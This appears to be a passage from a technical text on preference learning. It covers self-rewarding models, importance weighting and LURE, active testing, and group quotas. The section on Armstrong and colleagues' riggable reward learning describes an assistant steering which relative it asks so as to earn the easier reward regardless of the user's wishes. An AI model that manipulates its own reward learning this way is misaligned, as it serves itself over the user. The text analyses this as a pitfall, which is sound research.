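A model can also supply the labels. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) popularised this approach. Its model wrote several responses to a prompt and scored each out of five against written criteria. The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and the cycle repeated. Between the first and third rounds, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) added a step in which the model judges its own judgements and trains on the results.

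Self-judging can help because a model may recognise a good reply more reliably than it writes one. Where its judgement is no better than its existing preferences, the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose it gives response A a probability p. If it labels A as preferred with that same probability, the average push on its prediction is

p · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · p = 0

so it learns nothing on average. If it always records the response it favours, every label pushes it towards certainty. A 60% prediction on the holiday question heads for 100%, and the 30% prediction for respecting an informed refusal heads for zero.

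The damage would also not show up in the model's own records. The model's loss on the refusal comparisons starts at 0.36 and falls when measured against its own labels, but against raters' preferences it starts at 1.20 and reaches 4.6 when the probability of the respectful reply has fallen to 1%. Any selection rule that used the self-labelled loss would treat informed refusal as already learned.

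*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tested how well models label standard preference data. Models with about a billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. A 14-billion-parameter model matched 71% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which came from language models, and 47% of the labels in HH-RLHF, which are human judgements about helpfulness and harm. People agree with one another on only about 63% of HH-RLHF, so even a good judge would score far below 100%.

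They also examined the models' internal activations for signs of whose preferences a judge can distinguish. They recorded the activations for each response, then compared the averages for preferred and rejected responses. On standard datasets, preference training moved these averages up to 40% further apart. On PRISM, whose participants are more diverse, the averages were distinct before instruction and preference training but much closer, or indistinguishable, afterwards. The researchers infer that aligned models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream.

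That worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. The PRISM comparison rests on plots of the averages, and nobody asked the aligned models to judge the pairs. The distance between averages is also only a rough indication of what a model can tell apart. On the standard datasets, preference training widened that distance but usually changed the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the activations by less than 3 points. The finding is still a good reason to test a judge on each group's own choices before using it to label data for that group.

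To reduce the number of human labels needed, Galatolo and Beloucif suggest training such a classifier on about 500 comparisons from a group and letting it label the rest. They tried this for PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. In six of eight set-ups, the resulting model's replies were closer in wording to the group's preferred responses than the replies of a model trained directly on all the group's labels. Comparing wording is a weak substitute for asking the participants which replies they prefer.

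A model's output can become less varied even when a separate model judges it. Gao and colleagues used an outside reward model and a bonus for variety, but training using GRPO with two samples still reduced the number of distinct answers in every ten from 4.3 to 2.7.

### A blind spot is not an incentive

All of these failures can occur even if the model gains nothing from them. The same is true when badly served users leave and the next round of data contains fewer of them. A different problem arises when a system can earn more reward by influencing what it learns to value. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, 2020) analyses this problem for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it.

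A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. Suppose an assistant must find out whether a user wants frank or gentle advice by asking either her brother or her grandmother. The brother says "frank" 90% of the time and the grandmother 20%. The developers have set the reward to follow whatever the relative says. If the assistant can earn 10 for frank advice but only 4 for gentle advice, its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 if it asks the brother and 5.2 if it asks the grandmother. An assistant that maximises reward will therefore ask the brother, regardless of what the user wants.

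A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends on a fact about the world that the agent can't change, and the agent's observations serve only as evidence about that fact. Here the fact is what the user wants. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that she wants frank advice. The brother says "frank" 95% of the time if she wants it and 85% if she doesn't. The grandmother says "frank" 35% of the time if she wants it and 5% if she doesn't.

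| Relative asked | Chance of hearing "frank" | Probability she wants frank advice after "frank" | After "gentle" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | 90% | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Grandmother | 20% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The average is the same whoever the assistant asks, so the assistant can't expect to steer the result towards the easier reward. This condition, called unriggability, removes the incentive to steer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that every unriggable process is uninfluenceable if the range of possible environments is rich enough.

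A system that defines the reward as whatever raters click on doesn't meet the stricter standard, because a persuasive response can change what they click on. Training creates an incentive to do this only if it also credits a response for its effect on later rewards. GRPO, as described here, credits each response based only on the scores in its own group.

Removing the assistant's incentive to avoid certain conversations would not stop them from being overlooked. An assistant that treats a patient's wishes as a fixed fact gains nothing by avoiding the retired nurse who declines treatment in one line, but uncertainty sampling would still skip her conversation.

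## Importance weighting: undoing the learner's choice

Uncertainty sampling skips the retired nurse's conversation because it always picks the comparisons with the highest scores. A learner could instead pick at random, giving her conversation a small but known chance of reaching a rater. Importance weighting then counts each labelled comparison in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If conversations like hers have a one in fifty chance, each one a rater sees counts fifty times.

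Let q be a comparison's chance of selection and ℓ its loss. The comparison contributes ℓ/q if the learner selects it and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is

q · (ℓ/q) + (1 − q) · 0 = ℓ

Because the chance of selection cancels, adding up these contributions and dividing by the size of the pool gives, on average, the mean loss of the whole pool, even though people have labelled only part of it. The same cancellation applies to gradients, so each training step is on average the step the full pool would have produced.

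Suppose a learner working through the example pool asks about refusals 2% of the time and about everything else 10% of the time.

| Comparisons | Number in pool | Chance of selection | Expected labels | Weight | Number they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 800 | 10% | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Informed refusal | 150 | 2% | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Misrecorded | 50 | 10% | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Counting all 88 labels equally gives an average loss of about 0.365, whereas weighting them gives 0.465, the true average for the pool.

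Importance weighting doesn't require anyone to know which comparisons are about refusal, because the weights depend only on the lottery. This is an advantage over worst-group training with known groups. But the corrected target is just the average loss that random selection would have aimed at, so a view that loses under plain averaging still loses. The weights also can't replace missing evidence. A random sample of 88 comparisons would have included about 13 refusals, but this learner has only three, so it may still neglect the value however heavily those three are weighted.

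*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) describes uncorrected selection as a reweighting of the pool, which shifts the training data whenever the weights correlate with some feature of the responses. Importance weights undo this reweighting except where the original weight was zero.

### Deciding by coin toss

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a complete learning method on this identity. Examples arrive one at a time, and for each one the learner does the following:

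1. Calculate a probability p from the example and everything learned so far.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability p.
3. On heads, ask for the label and store the example with a weight of 1/p. On tails, move on.
4. Choose the candidate model with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples.

Their basic guarantee applies when p never falls below some minimum, p_min. Suppose there are H candidate models, losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the learner has seen T examples. Then with probability of at least 1 − δ, every candidate's weighted loss is within

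(√2 / p_min) · √((ln H + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true loss. The margin shrinks to zero as T grows, so the learner eventually finds the best candidate. Statisticians call this consistency. The minimum appears in the denominator because a smaller p allows larger weights, and one heavily weighted example can then throw off the whole estimate. In the worst case the method needs 2/p_min² times as many examples as ordinary supervised learning, which is 200 times as many for a minimum of 10% and 20,000 times for a minimum of 1%.

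A minimum query probability can correct the case where uncertainty sampling never asks about one of four groups. In a sample of 1,000 examples, 50 come from the overlooked group. With a minimum of 10%, the learner gets labels for about five of them and counts each ten times. It then estimates about 50 errors for its current threshold and 25 for the better one, so it switches. With a minimum of 1%, there is a 61% chance that the learner gets no labels from the group, and a single label would count as 100 examples, twice the group's real size. The estimate is still right on average, but the learner needs many more examples before the estimate is reliable.

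Beygelzimer and colleagues also proposed a rule for setting p, called loss-weighting. The learner keeps every candidate whose weighted loss is close to the lowest so far, and sets p to the largest possible difference between any two of these candidates' losses on the new example. If one of them would have a loss of 0.1 on the nurse's conversation and another a loss of 0.8, p is at least 0.7.

This rule can safely set p to zero when all the surviving candidates would have the same loss on an example, because its label can't help to choose between them. Skipping the label makes every candidate's estimated loss too low by the same amount, so the differences between candidates remain correct. The paper proves that, with high probability, the best candidate always survives and the chosen candidate's excess loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

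If the best candidate model has zero loss and some technical quantities are bounded, the number of labels needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples. Otherwise, the bound has a further term proportional to that model's loss times the number of examples. For the logistic loss used in preference learning, the bound also has a multiplier that rises steeply with the range of predictions. If reward differences can reach 3 in either direction, the multiplier is about 80 or more, so the theorem guarantees a saving only when the best model's loss is close to zero. Persistent disagreement among raters would keep the loss higher than that.

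The method did better in experiments than its worst case. In a test on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s, the learner performed about as well as one that had seen every label, while asking for fewer than a third of them. Another version replaced the list of surviving candidates with ten decision trees and set a minimum query probability of 0.1. On five standard datasets, it used 40% to 82% of the labels, and its error rate ranged from 3.1 points below that of full labelling to 0.8 points above. These overall error rates don't show how the method treated rare groups. The minimum query probability matters for such groups because ten trees, like a hundred networks, can all be wrong about the same examples.

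*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) describes a learner that doesn't need to keep a list of candidate models. For each new example, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error so far, then the best model that would give this example the opposite answer. If the two errors are close, the learner always asks for the label. Otherwise it asks with a lower probability that never reaches zero.

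This rule favours rare groups, since changing the answer for a few people barely changes the average error. In the four-group example, the gap for an example from the overlooked group is at most about 2.5 percentage points, so by the paper's formula the learner would ask about every such example until it had seen at least 35,000 examples in all. The labels also remain usable if developers later switch to another kind of model. That isn't true of data collected by a rule that skips everything its own candidates agree on, because a new model might answer the skipped examples differently.

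### Choosing from a fixed pool

Most active learning starts with a fixed pool rather than a stream, and removes examples from it one by one. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the simple weights are wrong in this setting.

Suppose a learner picks M examples from a pool of N, one at a time and without replacement, and q is now the chance that it picks a particular remaining example next. The simple weight 1/(Nq), which compares q with the chance under a uniform draw from the original pool, doesn't fully correct for the learner's choices, because later draws cover only the examples that remain.

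The error is easiest to see when the learner draws at random until it has labelled everything. The obvious weights then fall steadily from 1 to 1/N and average (N + 1)/(2N), or about a half. In the example pool, the estimated average loss would be 0.23 instead of 0.465, even with every label available. After 100 labels the estimate is 0.44, so the error is smaller.

Farquhar and colleagues first repair this by splitting the pool at every step into labelled and unlabelled examples. The new draw, with its obvious weight, estimates the contribution of the examples that were unlabelled before the draw. The losses of those already labelled are known, so the learner adds them exactly. Each step gives an estimate that is right on average, and the learner averages the M estimates. But early labels count for more than late ones, even if the learner picks at random. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000,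 the first has a weight of 1.099 and the last 0.901.

Their final version, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), combines the steps so that the expected weight is 1 at every position. The m-th label gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1 / ((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

The product (N − m + 1) · q is the ratio of the example's chance of being picked to its chance under a uniform draw from the remaining examples. If the two chances are equal, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. When the learner picks the first of 100 examples to label from a pool of 1,000, an example with a tenth of the uniform chance gets a weight of 9.1, and one with three times the uniform chance gets 0.4. If the learner labels the whole pool, every weight is 1.

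### When the chance is zero

LURE is unbiased only if every example still in the pool has a chance above zero of being picked next. This is the coverage condition. Farquhar and colleagues also calculate what happens when it fails. If the learner can never pick a certain set of examples,

average corrected loss = true loss − (total loss of the unreachable examples) / N

If the learner never asks about informed refusal, the corrected loss omits the 150 refusals. They contribute 150 × 1.2 / 1,000 = 0.18 to the pool's true loss of 0.465, so the corrected loss is 0.285. Because losses can't be negative, this error always makes a model look better than it is.

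The error can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Compared with the model that urges treatment, a rival might have learned to respect informed refusal, with a loss of 0.2 on those comparisons, but have a slightly higher loss of 0.21 on friendly tone. The rival's true average loss is 0.323, far better than the other model's 0.465. But without the refusals, the rival's corrected loss is 0.293, so it looks slightly worse.

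Uncertainty sampling usually fails the coverage condition, because taking the highest-scoring comparison leaves the others with no chance of being chosen at that step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the learner either turn its scores into probabilities and sample from them, or pick at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise follow its usual rule. Both fixes cover only comparisons already in the pool. If the model never wrote a reply that accepts the nurse's decision, no comparison contains one, and weighting can't make up for its absence.

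### The price in variance

If the learner makes a share e of its picks uniformly at random, every example's chance of being picked is at least e times what it would be under uniform sampling, so no LURE weight can exceed 1/e. This limit is 10 if 10% of the picks are random and 100 if 1% are. Examples that the learner's own rule would never choose get weights near the limit.

The table assumes that the learner collects 100 labels, and that the rule itself never picks refusals and spreads its choices evenly over the other 850 comparisons. The calculation treats the picks as independent, which is close enough for a pool of 1,000. Refusal's true contribution to the average loss is 0.18, and the fifth column gives the standard error of the estimate.

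| Share picked at random | Weight of a refusal | Expected refusals | Chance of no refusals | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 15 | under 0.001% | 0.04 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.5 | 22% | 0.15 | 45 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.15 | 86% | 0.46 | 6 |

The effective sample size is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), here calculated from the expected sums. It estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative. With 1% random picks, most runs contain no refusals and so underestimate the loss. When a refusal is picked, it adds 1.2 to the estimated average loss instead of 0.18. These errors average out over many runs, but a developer usually has only one run.

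Limiting the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. If the correct weight for refusal is 100 and the developer caps it at 10, refusal has a tenth of its proper influence.

All of this assumes the learner recorded its probabilities. Anyone using a dataset without that record has to estimate them, and the correction may then be weak. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The share of cases that complied with the test was 50.7% overall but higher among problems the model had answered correctly. The paper estimated each problem's chance of a correct answer from its number of steps and weighted the problems accordingly. This removed 23% of the gap with one method of estimation and 34% with another. Weights that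 varied only with the number of steps couldn't correct for other differences between the problems the model solved and those it missed.

### Two biases that can cancel

Even exact weights may not improve a trained model. Farquhar and colleagues compared training with and without them in two settings. In the first, they fitted a straight line to curved data. The learner had picked many unusual points, which pulled the unweighted line away from the one the full pool would have given, and the weights brought it nearly back. In the second, they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using a pool with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss without increasing its variance, yet the network trained with them did slightly worse on new images. In three variations on this experiment, the weighted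 networks did slightly worse than the unweighted ones in two and about as well in the other.

They attribute this to two opposing biases. An active learner tends to choose surprising examples, so its unweighted loss is higher than the population's. A flexible network also fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes the training loss too low. For the straight line, overfitting was small and the selection bias dominated, so removing that bias helped. For the digits, the two biases were similar in size and partly cancelled, but the weights removed only the selection bias. On a harder set of clothing images, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias.

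The account is plausible and fits the measured biases, but the biases cancel only if the learner picks hard examples too often. If it avoids a hard value instead, the training loss is too low, as with the 0.365 in the example pool, and overfitting lowers it further. So these results are weak grounds for leaving out the weights when the learner has been avoiding the comparisons it predicts worst. The experiments also measured average performance, which could improve while a rare class got worse.

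### When the weights wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a more basic problem. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weightings gave results they couldn't distinguish from no weighting. When they combined nine runs for each weighting by majority vote, on average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image. Individual runs that shared a weighting but started from different random values agreed 78% of the time.

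The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small follow-up study, again found that importance weighting had a strong effect early in training that later faded.

As in worst-group training, a large network that fits every example doesn't have to trade one example's loss against another's. The form of the loss explains the rest. Let z be the reward difference in favour of the recorded choice. When z is large, the loss is very close to e^(−z), and a weight of 10 gives

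10 · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 2.3))

Counting an example ten times has the same effect as reducing the model's reward difference, z, by 2.3. That is a large change when z is 3 and a negligible one when z is 100. If the network fits every example, training keeps increasing z, and the weight matters less and less.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) made this precise for linear models when a straight boundary can separate the classes in the training data. Whatever the weights, training approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

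*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to weights that change during training, as they do in most forms of worst-group training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. In linear models with a squared loss and more parameters than examples, every training step moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs, and only one point that such steps can reach fits all the data. The weights therefore affect the steps training takes but not the solution it reaches. For instance, a model with two parameters, both starting at zero, might be trained on a single example whose two inputs are both 1 and whose target is 2. Each step changes both parameters by the same amount, so training ends with both at 1 whatever weight the example has.

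They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, provided that training is long and the weights settle at values above zero. A weight of zero is different because it removes the example from the data. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing most of the images of one class clearly changed the network's predictions, and giving the remaining images more weight didn't change them back. If the same holds for preference data, a learner that skips most conversations about informed refusal may not be able to make up for it by giving more weight to the few it kept.

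In theory, weights can still work where raters disagree. Suppose a filter keeps every record of the plain answer to the holiday question but discards half the records of the aunt answer. A 60–40 split becomes 60–20, and the model learns a 75% probability for the plain answer. Counting each remaining aunt record twice restores 60%. This works in a large network too, because no model can fit both answers to an identical comparison if it doesn't know who is answering. Xu and colleagues prove that in linear models, the weights still determine the solution on the part of the data that can't be separated. The weights' effect fades for values like informed refusal, where raters agree and a network can fit every record.

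### Keeping the weights effective

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, and ordinary fine-tuning may already stop early enough. Byrd and Lipton note that developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, while the most extreme importance weights took more than 100 passes to lose their effect. A preference model that sees its data only a few times should therefore still respond to importance weights.

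In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the importance weights' effect, because it stops z from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton weren't satisfied with the penalty, since it makes the weights' influence depend on an unrelated setting that nobody knows how to choose. Zhai and colleagues prove that in wide networks the penalty must noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, or the result will stay close to that of unweighted training. This agrees with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who got worst-group training to work only with early stopping or an unusually heavy penalty.

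Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function instead. They replace its exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z. A weight of 10 then gives

10 · (1/z) = 1 / (z/10)

Now the weight has the same effect as dividing the reward difference by ten, and that effect doesn't fade as z grows. In image tests with networks that fitted all their training data, the weighted new loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9 percentage points. With early stopping, the weighted new loss was still better on one dataset and similar or better on the other.

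Their theory also suggests that the usual weights are too small. If one class is ten times as common as the other, importance weighting gives the rare class a weight of 10, but their result for 1/z gives a weight of around 1,000. In practice they used smaller powers of the ratio, partly to keep training stable. A developer who follows this advice is using the weights to help a network generalise well on rare examples, and no longer to correct the estimate of the average loss. Discarding data from the common groups until all groups were the same size was also a strong alternative. In preference learning, the loss also determines how reward differences become probabilities, and a different tail would change that relation for confident predictions.

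### A test on reward models

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied importance weighting to language reward models. They weren't correcting for which comparisons a learner chose. A reward model learns from responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and it becomes less accurate as the language model changes. They therefore retrained it on the old comparisons, each weighted by

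(chance that the current model writes both responses) / (chance that the original model wrote both)

Coverage holds in principle, because a language model gives every response some probability above zero. But that probability can be tiny, which can make the weight very large, and the bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. Weighted preference optimization leaves out the original model's probability and uses only the current model's. By the same analysis, its weights would be correct only if the original model had been equally likely to write any response.

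With two rounds of reweighting, a model with 1 billion parameters won 71.4% of comparisons against reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for standard reinforcement learning. A third round raised the win rate to 73.6%. A larger reward model judged the comparisons in place of people. The method also beat standard reinforcement learning in the other settings tested, including a chatbot task, where the gains were smaller.

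It is less clear how much of this came from the weights. To control the variance, the researchers raised every weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed the drift penalty to measure drift from the previous round's model instead of the original. In a test with a single run of each version, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the new penalty alone won 67.5%, and the full method with three rounds won 71.7%, so most of the improvement in that test came from the penalty. The results show that mild reweighting can be useful in a reward model, but not that full importance weights would be stable.

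### Weighting an evaluation

Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE more strongly for evaluating a finished model than for training one. Evaluation doesn't change the model, so the weights keep their effect, and overfitting doesn't distort the estimate as long as the test comparisons weren't used in training. The original identity then applies, and it holds for any model.

Weighting can even make an evaluation more precise than random testing. If an evaluator could draw comparisons from the example pool in proportion to their losses, a refusal comparison would come up at 2.58 times the uniform rate and get a weight of 0.39, for a weighted loss of 0.465. A friendly-tone comparison would come up at 0.43 times the uniform rate and get a weight of 2.33. Its weighted loss would also be 0.465, so any single draw would give the pool's exact average loss.

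Nobody can do this, because the losses are unknown until people have answered. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes this ideal as the standard for such methods, which in practice have to guess where the losses are high. A bad guess, such as that the nurse's conversation is easy, makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it unless it reduces some comparison's chance of being chosen to zero. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that random testing is unbiased too, so LURE is worth using only if it reduces the variance.

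*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that LURE-based methods designed for classification often fail to beat random testing when a model has to generate long written answers. The paper's alternative groups test questions by how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, then divides the labels among the groups. This method was consistently more accurate than random testing and is unbiased in theory. The experiments used questions whose answers a program could reduce to a standard form. Most questions about values are open-ended, and the paper says that open-ended answers are still difficult.

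An unbiased average can also hide how little the evaluator knows about one value. With 100 labels and a tenth of the picks random, the estimated loss on informed refusal has a standard error of about 1.0, for a loss of only 1.2. If someone has marked the refusals in advance, the evaluator can use half the labels on them, then weight each of those labels by 0.3 and each of the others by 1.7. This gives a usable estimate for refusal and an unbiased one for the whole pool.

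## Safeguards that the learner does not control

Marking the refusals in advance takes part of the choice away from the learner, because a person decides what deserves attention before the model's predictions can affect it. Other safeguards do this too, but they require different amounts of prior knowledge. Someone can choose a share of the questions at random without knowing who might be neglected, but needs a list of groups to set a quota.

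### A random share of the questions

A developer can reserve some labels for comparisons drawn at random from the pool, whatever the model predicts. If a group makes up 2% of the pool, 149 such queries have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the developer reserves 100 of 1,000 labels, the chance is 87%, and the queries include two of the group's comparisons on average.

Two comparisons might reveal that the model is confidently wrong about patients like the retired nurse, but they are too few to measure how well it serves them. Estimating a group's accuracy to within 10 percentage points can take 96 of its comparisons, and so about 4,800 random queries. The guarantee assumes only that the draws are random and that the group is in the pool. Choosing a share of queries at random also satisfies LURE's coverage condition.

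Dasgupta and Freund (2023), in *Active learning using region-based sampling*, pair every targeted query with a random one. They don't assume that similar examples have similar labels, so the labels in any small region could contradict those in the larger region around it, and the learner needs random queries to discover this. Making half the queries random loses little where targeted queries achieve little. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active methods often did well with simulated preferences about recorded behaviour in control tasks, but with crowd workers' preferences, none of them beat its own random version.

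### Sampling by cluster

Random queries find small groups slowly. The hierarchical method that Dasgupta and Hsu proposed for their four-group problem tries to speed this up while keeping an element of chance:

1. Arrange the unlabelled examples in a tree, with one cluster containing everything at the top and single examples at the bottom.
2. Pick a cluster, with a higher chance for clusters that are large or may contain mixed labels, and ask about a random example from it.
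3. When the labels show that a cluster divides into purer parts, replace it with those parts.
4. When the budget runs out, give every example its cluster's majority label and train any model on the result.

Suppose the tree first separates the left two groups from the right two. The minority label makes up 10% of the left cluster and 5% of the right, so the learner draws twice as many questions from the left cluster as from the right. One in ten of the left-cluster questions comes from the group that uncertainty sampling never selected, so that group gets 6.7% of all questions, slightly more than its 5% share of the data.

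The main guarantee covers a simpler version that picks clusters in proportion to their size. Suppose the tree can be cut into m clusters whose majority labels are wrong for a share ε of the data, and η is an error allowance at least as large as ε. With the setting used in the experiments, the learner's labels are then wrong for at most 3ε + η of the data, with high probability, after a number of queries roughly proportional to m/η. This doesn't protect small groups, because with η at 2%, every label in a group that makes up 2% of the data could be wrong.

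The method can find very rare classes. On a set of 43,500 space shuttle records, where the smallest of seven classes made up 0.014%, it found at least one example of every class after 880 queries, while random selection needed more than 8,000. But the clusters have to match the distinctions that matter. When Dasgupta and Hsu clustered newsgroup posts by raw word counts, the clusters were poor, and they had to try other ways of representing the text.

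Dasgupta and Hsu also describe a case where their method does worse than random selection. Two clusters each hold half the data. In one, 5% of examples have the minority label, and in the other 50% do, so the second gets ten times as many queries. If splitting the second cluster cannot make it purer, those queries are wasted.

Holiday questions on which raters split evenly could form such a cluster. The first cluster could contain friendly-tone comparisons and a small pocket about informed refusal. Out of 1,000 queries, about 91 would go to the first cluster, and four or five of those would reach the pocket. Random selection would reach the pocket about 25 times.

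A second theorem guarantees that either the learner samples the regions worth dividing at least half as often as random selection would, or its error is already at most about twice that of the best division. Here, separating out the pocket would lower the total error only from 27.5% to 25%, so the learner is within that limit even if it gets the whole pocket wrong.

Dasgupta and Freund address this with overlapping regions. Their learner targets an example if two regions containing it lean strongly towards opposite labels. Where the labels are evenly mixed throughout, it stops asking targeted questions. By their rule of thumb, detecting a 60–40 split should take about 25 labels per region, but the proof requires more than 4,800, which few labelling budgets would allow.

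*D-CALM* (Hassan and Alikhani, 2023) divides labels among clusters of texts in proportion to the model's error rate in each. If the model is wrong 40% of the time in one cluster and 10% in another, the first gets 40 of a batch of 50 labels and the second gets 10. The method then splits each cluster into as many parts as it has labels and asks about the text in each part that the model is least certain about. Hassan and Alikhani tested it on eight text datasets with five labelling budgets each. With the language model BERT, it beat random selection in 33 of the 40 comparisons and ordinary uncertainty sampling in 32.

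After one round of choosing examples from a collection of hate speech, uncertainty sampling had picked more than 25 texts attacking Jews but fewer than five attacking people of colour. D-CALM picked twice as many texts attacking people of colour as uncertainty sampling did, and twice as many attacking disabled people as random selection did.

These gains depend on labels outside the stated budget. D-CALM measures each cluster's error rate on a separate set of at least 500 labelled texts, while the budgets ranged from 100 to 300 labels. Without that set, the learner would have to estimate its own errors. The method could also waste queries in the same way as Dasgupta and Hsu's method where the errors come from disagreement among people.

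### Quotas for known groups

If the pool records which group each comparison comes from, a quota can guarantee a small group some labels. For a group that makes up 2% of the pool, reserving half of 1,000 labels raises its total from about 20 to 500, provided the pool contains that many comparisons from the group.

*Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2023) combines a quota with active learning in a method called FARE. After a first random batch, FARE divides half of its queries equally between two groups. It uses the other half on examples where ten classifiers disagree, each trained with a different random tenth of the labels flipped. Importance weights correct for the uneven sampling. Training also limits the fairness gap, defined here as the difference between the groups in how often the model correctly identifies positive examples, with a target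 of at most 0.1.

| Dataset | Accuracy, FARE | Accuracy, random | Gap, FARE | Gap, random | Gap, FAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 83.1% | 82.5% | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| Bank marketing | 81.5% | 81.3% | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| German credit | 66.8% | 66.6% | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.124 |
| Adult income | 83.6% | 83.1% | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.102 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 64.3% | 64.6% | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.304 |
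| Communities and crime | 95.9% | 95.0% | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

Random selection did nearly as well when training enforced the same limit, so most of the fairness seems to come from the limit rather than the quota. FARE's main benefit was that it needed fewer labels. On three datasets, it matched random selection's final accuracy with between half and about 70% of the labels. FAL, the method from *Fair Active Learning* (2020), chooses examples by weighing accuracy against the predicted reduction in unfairness from each label. Those predictions come from the current model, which may partly explain why FAL often missed the target, although it also doesn't enforce a limit.

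The direct evidence for the quota is weaker than Camilleri and colleagues suggest when they call it "absolutely critical". On simulated data with one very small group, removing the quota raised the gap from 0.095 to 0.123, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. Meeting the target also lowered accuracy on this data. FARE's accuracy was 58.8%, while FAL reached 90.0% with a gap of 0.402.

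*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that, unlike a fixed quota, responds to which groups need more data. Each round, it samples from the group with the highest plausible loss, collecting one example for training and another for measuring the loss. The plausible loss is the measured loss plus a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as the group's sample grows. If any group has fewer than t^ξ training examples after t rounds, it is sampled first. With ξ at 0.5, every group has at least about 100 training examples after 10,000 rounds, even if the model seems to serve it well.

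Under the adaptive method, the worst group's loss provably approaches the lowest achievable level, and for common classifiers the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The proof assumes that more data from a group always helps that group, and that the best model for a group performs better on that group than on any other. In tests on faces, the adaptive method's accuracy on the worst group was 94.6%, compared with 93.3% when sampling followed the dataset's natural proportions and 91.9% with equal quotas. On pictures of clothing, the adaptive method reached 93.6% and both alternatives reached 89.3%. On census income data, all the methods were within half a point of each other.

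In simulations, a learner that always sampled whichever group currently looked worst, with no forced exploration of the others, often settled on the wrong mix of groups. The worst-off group may also be unable to improve further. Shekhar and colleagues simulated a group whose accuracy had a low ceiling, then added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. With that term, the other group's accuracy was 4 points higher and the worst-off group's was about the same.

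*Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion et al., 2022) proposes a rule in which a developer gives each group's performance a weight, and the next label comes from the group where it should raise the weighted total most per dollar. This is provably optimal if every group has diminishing returns and data from one group doesn't change how much another gains from its own data. In a simulation of genetic risk scores for people of European and African ancestry, always sampling the group with the lower score spent the whole budget on European data, even after more of it had almost stopped helping. The weighted rule found nearly optimal allocations for a wide range of weights. Cai and colleagues set up the simulation so that the African group's scores improved faster, so it shows that always sampling the lower-scoring group can fail, but not how often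 it does.

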